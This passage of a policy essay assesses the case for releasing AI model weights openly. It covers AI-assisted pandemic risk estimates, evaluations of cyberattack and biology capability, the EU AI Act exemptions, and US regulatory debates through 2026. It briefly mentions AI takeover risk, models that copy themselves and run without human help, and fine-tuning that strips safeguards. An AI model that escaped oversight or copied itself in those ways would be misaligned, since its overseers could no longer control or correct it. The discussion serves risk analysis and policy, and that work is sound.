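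He started from the roughly 30 million deaths from COVID-19 and assumed that release would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A rise of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year, so to reach his total, the rise must be about 0.33% or some of the pandemics must be worse than COVID-19. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. The estimate also assumes that the alternative to release is a closed model with good safeguards. If commercial safeguards are as weak as Biderman said in 2023, release would add fewer deaths than he estimated.

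Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights could justify expected deaths on this scale. The risk that AI systems would take control from humans, which he put at roughly 30%, changed his assessment. He thought open weights would reduce this risk by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. Because the expected death toll was large and the benefit uncertain, he would not campaign for release, but he also advised people who worried mainly about an AI takeover not to campaign against it. He added that the benefit of release would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

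His argument depends almost entirely on the research benefit, but a commenter on the post doubted that this benefit was large. The commenter said safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's biggest models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the benefit by releasing capable small models, which would become dangerous somewhat later than larger ones.

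Greenblatt expected release to become harmful on balance once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help. He was less sure about models that could greatly accelerate research on new biological weapons, but thought releasing those would probably be bad too. He also opposed releases that would reveal important training methods unknown to competitors. His limits based on abilities are more useful than the limit of a quadrillion parameters that EleutherAI set in 2021, because a developer can test a model for dangerous abilities, and a model with fewer parameters may have them.

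### The gap between open and closed models in 2026

In 2021 the public had to wait about two years for a GPT-3-size model. By late 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best public closed ones by a few months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months, up from its 2025 estimate of three. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real gap could be longer.

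Open models are further behind in hacking. In mid-2026, AISI measured a gap of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months in 2025. In October, Barry estimated a gap near the top of AISI's 2026 range in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

A developer that withholds a model today will therefore usually see someone else release one about as good within the year. That makes EleutherAI's argument that withholding is futile stronger for any single developer than it was in 2021. Withholding may still achieve something when all the leading developers do it. The gap between open and closed models exists because these developers keep their best models closed, and AISI regards it as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed systems, before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. Releasing the weights of a frontier model would remove that time.

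The security case in Kapoor and colleagues' paper also depends on this head start, because it assumes defenders will keep better access to the best tools. Models' cyberattack abilities have grown a great deal since then. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. Neither faced active defenders, so the result may overstate what they could do against a well-protected company.

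Running these models is also cheap. A long attempt at one of these simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed worse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that misuse of the largest open-weight models will come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes expertise and a lot of computing power. That would fit EleutherAI's picture of a few dangerous and well-funded actors. The argument is plausible for fine-tuning, but at these prices someone who only wants to use a model probably needs very little money.

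### Biological weapons

The best direct evidence on whether language models help novices in a laboratory is fairly reassuring about 2025 models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, who had eight weeks to work without instruction on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

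Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. So few people finished that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, though this difference could be chance. The group with models also had more people reach each intermediate step, with few exceptions. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

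If the best models of mid-2025 helped novices this little, GPT-3 almost certainly gave them no meaningful help with biological weapons. EleutherAI was right about the models it was writing about. The trial is much weaker evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026. By April, Kimi K2.6 already scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-5, which OpenAI released only two weeks before the trial ended.

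Developers have also become less confident that their models are harmless. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower of its thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns help with making known kinds of weapon. This was a judgement about the model's abilities and doesn't show that anyone has used it to make a weapon. In 2021 EleutherAI offered the reassurance that GPT-3 had been in use without a catastrophe, but a closed model's record under safeguards is weak evidence of what would happen if people could remove those safeguards.

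An open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, may already be as capable as Opus 5. It scores above Claude Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used, and Anthropic considered Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5. A general score doesn't show how much a model knows about weapons, especially if its developer filtered the training data, as EleutherAI's researchers did in *Deep Ignorance*. Someone would have to test Kimi specifically for that knowledge, ideally before release. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should set lower warning thresholds than developers of closed models, because they can't add safeguards later. Their framework has some authority because one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, makes the GLM models.

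## What EleutherAI asked of lawmakers

EleutherAI argued that if open models help safety research and withholding them prevents little harm, the law should at least not make release harder. It first made this argument to lawmakers in Europe, where a draft of the AI Act would have put many of the same duties on a volunteer project as on OpenAI.

### The draft AI Act

The spring 2023 draft of the AI Act exempted open source AI, except for commercial systems, systems with uses the Act banned or treated as risky, and all general-purpose models. In *AI Act open source exemption*, Open Future's April letter to the Parliament's negotiators, EleutherAI and seven other organisations accepted most of these limits and asked only that the exemption also cover general-purpose models. They pointed out that EleutherAI released its models for scientists and auditors to study and did not run them as a service.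 The text that Parliament adopted in June still denied the exemption to "foundation models", its term for large models with many possible uses.

In July, EleutherAI, Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future published a position paper with five requests:

1. Define "AI component", because the draft exempted open source components without explaining what they were.
2. State that developing such components together, or posting them in a public repository, does not bring a developer under the Act.
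3. Set up an AI Office to coordinate national regulators, and give open source developers a voice in it.
4. Let researchers test systems in real-world conditions, for instance through public demos, without losing the exemption for research.
5. Give all foundation models a few basic duties, and keep the heavier ones for models that are in commercial use or above some threshold.

The basic duties included documentation, risk assessment and checks on training data. The six organisations conceded that openness alone does not ensure good outcomes. They wrote that AI needs regulation, with standards, oversight and clear liability for harm.

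The paper left it unclear how much regulation an open model would face. The basic duties were to apply to foundation models put into service or on the market, but posting a model in a public repository was not supposed to count as either. Read literally, this would have let a developer post a model of any size on Hugging Face without owing even the basic duties.

The six organisations based this approach on drafts of two other European laws, on cybersecurity and product liability, which exempted non-commercial open source software and put the duties on any manufacturer that built it into a product. This works well when the danger is a faulty product, because regulators can hold the seller responsible, but it does little about deliberate misuse. Someone who downloads an image generator to make fake sexual pictures of a colleague is not selling a product, so the manufacturer's duties do not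 apply to them.

### EleutherAI's two examples

In a post about the position paper, EleutherAI wrote that it could not have done a project like Pythia, its family of research models, under the Parliament's text. It said each of more than 5,000 variants and checkpoints would have counted as a separate model, with its own documentation, testing and reporting. The April letter had put the number of registrations at nearly 2,500 (16 models times 154 checkpoints). EleutherAI did not explain the larger number.

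This was a good argument against the draft, because developers who released more would have faced a heavier burden. A company that published only a finished model would have registered it once, while EleutherAI would have had to register the thousands of checkpoints that made its experiments possible. But the argument assumes that regulators would have read the text strictly. They might have accepted one file for the whole family, since the checkpoints share their code, their design and most of their data.

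EleutherAI also said it could not meet the requirement to report energy use and environmental data for the computers it trained on. It did not own the computers, and cloud providers treated some of the information as proprietary. This was a real problem, but lawmakers could easily fix it without exempting anyone by accepting estimates or making the cloud providers disclose the data.

The position paper described requirements that volunteers would find harder to meet. The Parliament wanted developers to run a quality management system, which usually requires an intended final product and staff who know the law. It also wanted them to keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI had spent nearly three years without being a legal entity, so it would have been unclear who had to do this.

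### What the final law exempts

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Developers of these models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the models. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Open source developers don't have to write the documentation or inform other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

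To qualify for relief, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The developer does not have to publish the training data or checkpoints, so a fully open release like Pythia gets no more relief than one that omits them. Yet EleutherAI's best evidence for the research benefit came from the data and checkpoints.

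The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that transparency and an open licence were not enough to exempt such a model, and that compliance measures may be harder to apply after an open release. Critics of EleutherAI have raised the same worry about irreversibility.

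EleutherAI's own models are far below this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the largest Pythia model needed about

6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.2 × 10²² operations,

or about 1/460 of the threshold. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission also suggested that a language model should normally count as general-purpose only above 10²³ operations. Pythia falls short of that too, and so do the models in *Deep Ignorance*, at about 2.3 × 10²².

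The coalition got much of what it wanted, but governments and companies had also pressed for lighter rules, so it is hard to know how much credit it deserves. The final law has two levels of duties and an AI Office. It also requires less of open developers than the coalition had proposed, because the coalition wanted documentation to be a basic duty for everyone. Open source developers can skip the documentation that includes energy data, and other developers may estimate the energy figures. However, offering a model for download can still count as putting it on the market, and the research exemption still excludes real-world testing.

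The AI Act still gave open models special treatment in August 2026. That month, the law firm Cooley wrote in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that many other legal frameworks did not yet distinguish open-weight models from proprietary ones, and called the Act a notable exception.

EleutherAI promised in 2023 to comply with the final law as best it could, and to publish all its costs and any extra steps it had to take. It is unclear whether it has published such an account. It may have had little to report if its models fall outside the rules. An account would still have been useful, because the coalition described the draft's burdens without estimating them in hours or euros.

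### Public computing power and copyright

The Senate statement of October 2023 was mainly a request for money and legal clarity. Biderman urged senators to invest more in AI research through the Department of Energy, which runs some of the government's largest supercomputers. Biderman also asked them to fund the National AI Research Resource, a planned programme to give researchers computing power and data.

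Biderman argued that the United States was falling behind in public research. No American university had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five academic institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. EleutherAI, with the Canadian institute Mila and the German non-profit LAION, held the only major grant for advancing AI on the US government's largest supercomputer. Biderman also argued that closed models were no substitute for public research. In 2022 Google had developed Minerva, a language model for mathematics, but mathematicians could not use it, and EleutherAI was trying to reproduce it.

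EleutherAI stood to gain from the funding for computers it requested, but the request also addressed a gap in its case for release, because weights are of little use without computers to run them. The funding would not oblige anyone to publish weights, so people who oppose open release could support it too.

Biderman asked most emphatically for clarity about copyright and AI training. According to the statement, another organisation told Biderman every month that it wanted to be more open but did not feel comfortable without knowing where the law stood. Publishing training data shows copyright holders exactly what a developer used and makes the developer easier to sue, so companies that release only weights may be acting sensibly.

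This request could matter more for safety research than any exemption for open weights. Researchers need the training data to find out why a model repeats long passages, or whether it can infer scientific facts that the data doesn't state. But clarity would not necessarily help, because a clear rule that developers must license everything they train on would leave a small non-profit with much less data. Biderman asked that any solution protect access for researchers and auditors as well as companies.

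### The Commerce Department's inquiry

In 2024 the NTIA asked whether the government should restrict open weights. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, EleutherAI replied that restrictions would be costly and bring comparatively little benefit.

EleutherAI's 2021 essay was mostly about researchers, but the comment, as summarised, gave more attention to people who put models to use. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patients' records private. It can also decide what the model may do, study its internal behaviour while it is in use, and, if the training data is available as well as the weights, check that data for signs that the model is unsafe for a particular job. Open models also cost less to run, so more people can use them.

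These are good reasons for a hospital to prefer an open model, but they are less convincing as a reply to worries about misuse, because the hospital gets the benefits while strangers bear much of the risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which works on the dangers of AI that is smarter than humans, made this point in its own comment, arguing that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on people who had not consented to them.

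MIRI agreed with EleutherAI about the models of the day. It thought they were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, and it counted the benefit to outside researchers as a reason to make them more open. But it wanted to set a precedent for stronger models, under which a developer should publish weights only if it can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm. Its two main reasons were that a release can't be undone and that nobody can fully establish beforehand what a model can do. People keep finding better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods, so a model that seems harmless at release may become harmful later.

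The disagreement was therefore mostly about the burden of proof. According to the Open Source Initiative, EleutherAI judged restrictions by whether their benefits justified their drawbacks. MIRI wanted the developer to show that release was safe. MIRI's rule suits irreversible dangers, but it may be impossible to satisfy. MIRI itself wrote that being confident a model lacks a dangerous ability was "not currently feasible", and that fine-tuning would probably undo any such guarantee. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the release of almost any powerful model, including harmless ones.

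MIRI suggested that the government give researchers limited access to the internals of powerful models, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, so that they could study models without publishing them. Biderman wanted the same programme, but so that more people could do open research. MIRI also suggested research into models that resist fine-tuning on dangerous tasks, which it thought could plausibly make some releases safe. EleutherAI's 2025 filtering work had much the same aim, although the results so far would probably not give MIRI the confidence it asked for.

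MIRI also warned against relying for long on thresholds like the one in the AI Act. It cited an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10²⁵ operations, an equally capable model would need only an eighth as many and would fall below the threshold.

### The NTIA's answer

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to show that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them.

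This was a win for EleutherAI for the time being. NTIA measured marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues had proposed, and wanted significant evidence before the government limited access to any model. But it accepted much of MIRI's reasoning about the future. NTIA wrote that once an ability appears in an open-weight model, it may be impossible to remove from circulation, so restrictions work best before that happens. It also admitted that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model.

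NTIA's solution was to watch closed models for early warning. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a new ability appearing in a closed model and in an open one. Epoch AI estimated that this gap averaged about four months in 2026. That is very little time to notice a danger, agree on a response and put it into force, and NTIA said the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

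### American policy in late 2026

The Trump administration has not adopted general restrictions on open weights. Three people familiar with its plan for vetting advanced models before release told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*) that the plan would not cover open-weight models. The plan is voluntary, concerns cybersecurity, and follows an executive order of June 2026. In October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*) wrote that the government had still not published the plan and that it was unclear which models it covered.

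Exempting open models makes sense as long as they are less capable than the best closed ones. If that changed, a blanket exemption would be a mistake, because a test that found a problem after people had the weights would come too late.

Chinese models have been more contentious. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restrictions in July, after reports that some officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive replied to accusations that his company wanted a ban to protect its business. Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good.

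In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported no blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models by mid-October and described narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases. Lobbying continued into December, when *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) covered an appeal by the Business Software Alliance that stressed lower costs.

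EleutherAI signed the July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft also put on its website. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including OpenAI, whose decision to keep GPT-3's weights private had led to EleutherAI's founding. The letter is mostly about competition, cost and American leadership. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions, but it opposes prohibition. It argues that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use.

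The letter sets a lower standard for developers than EleutherAI sets for itself. The signatories call for public investment in computing power and shared datasets, much as Biderman did in 2023, but they do not promise to publish their own training data.

The July letter warns against "premature restrictions" but gives no test for when a restriction would no longer be premature. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compared policy in the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. It proposed basing the degree of openness on a rigorous risk assessment, which would put more of the burden of proof on the developer than the letter does.
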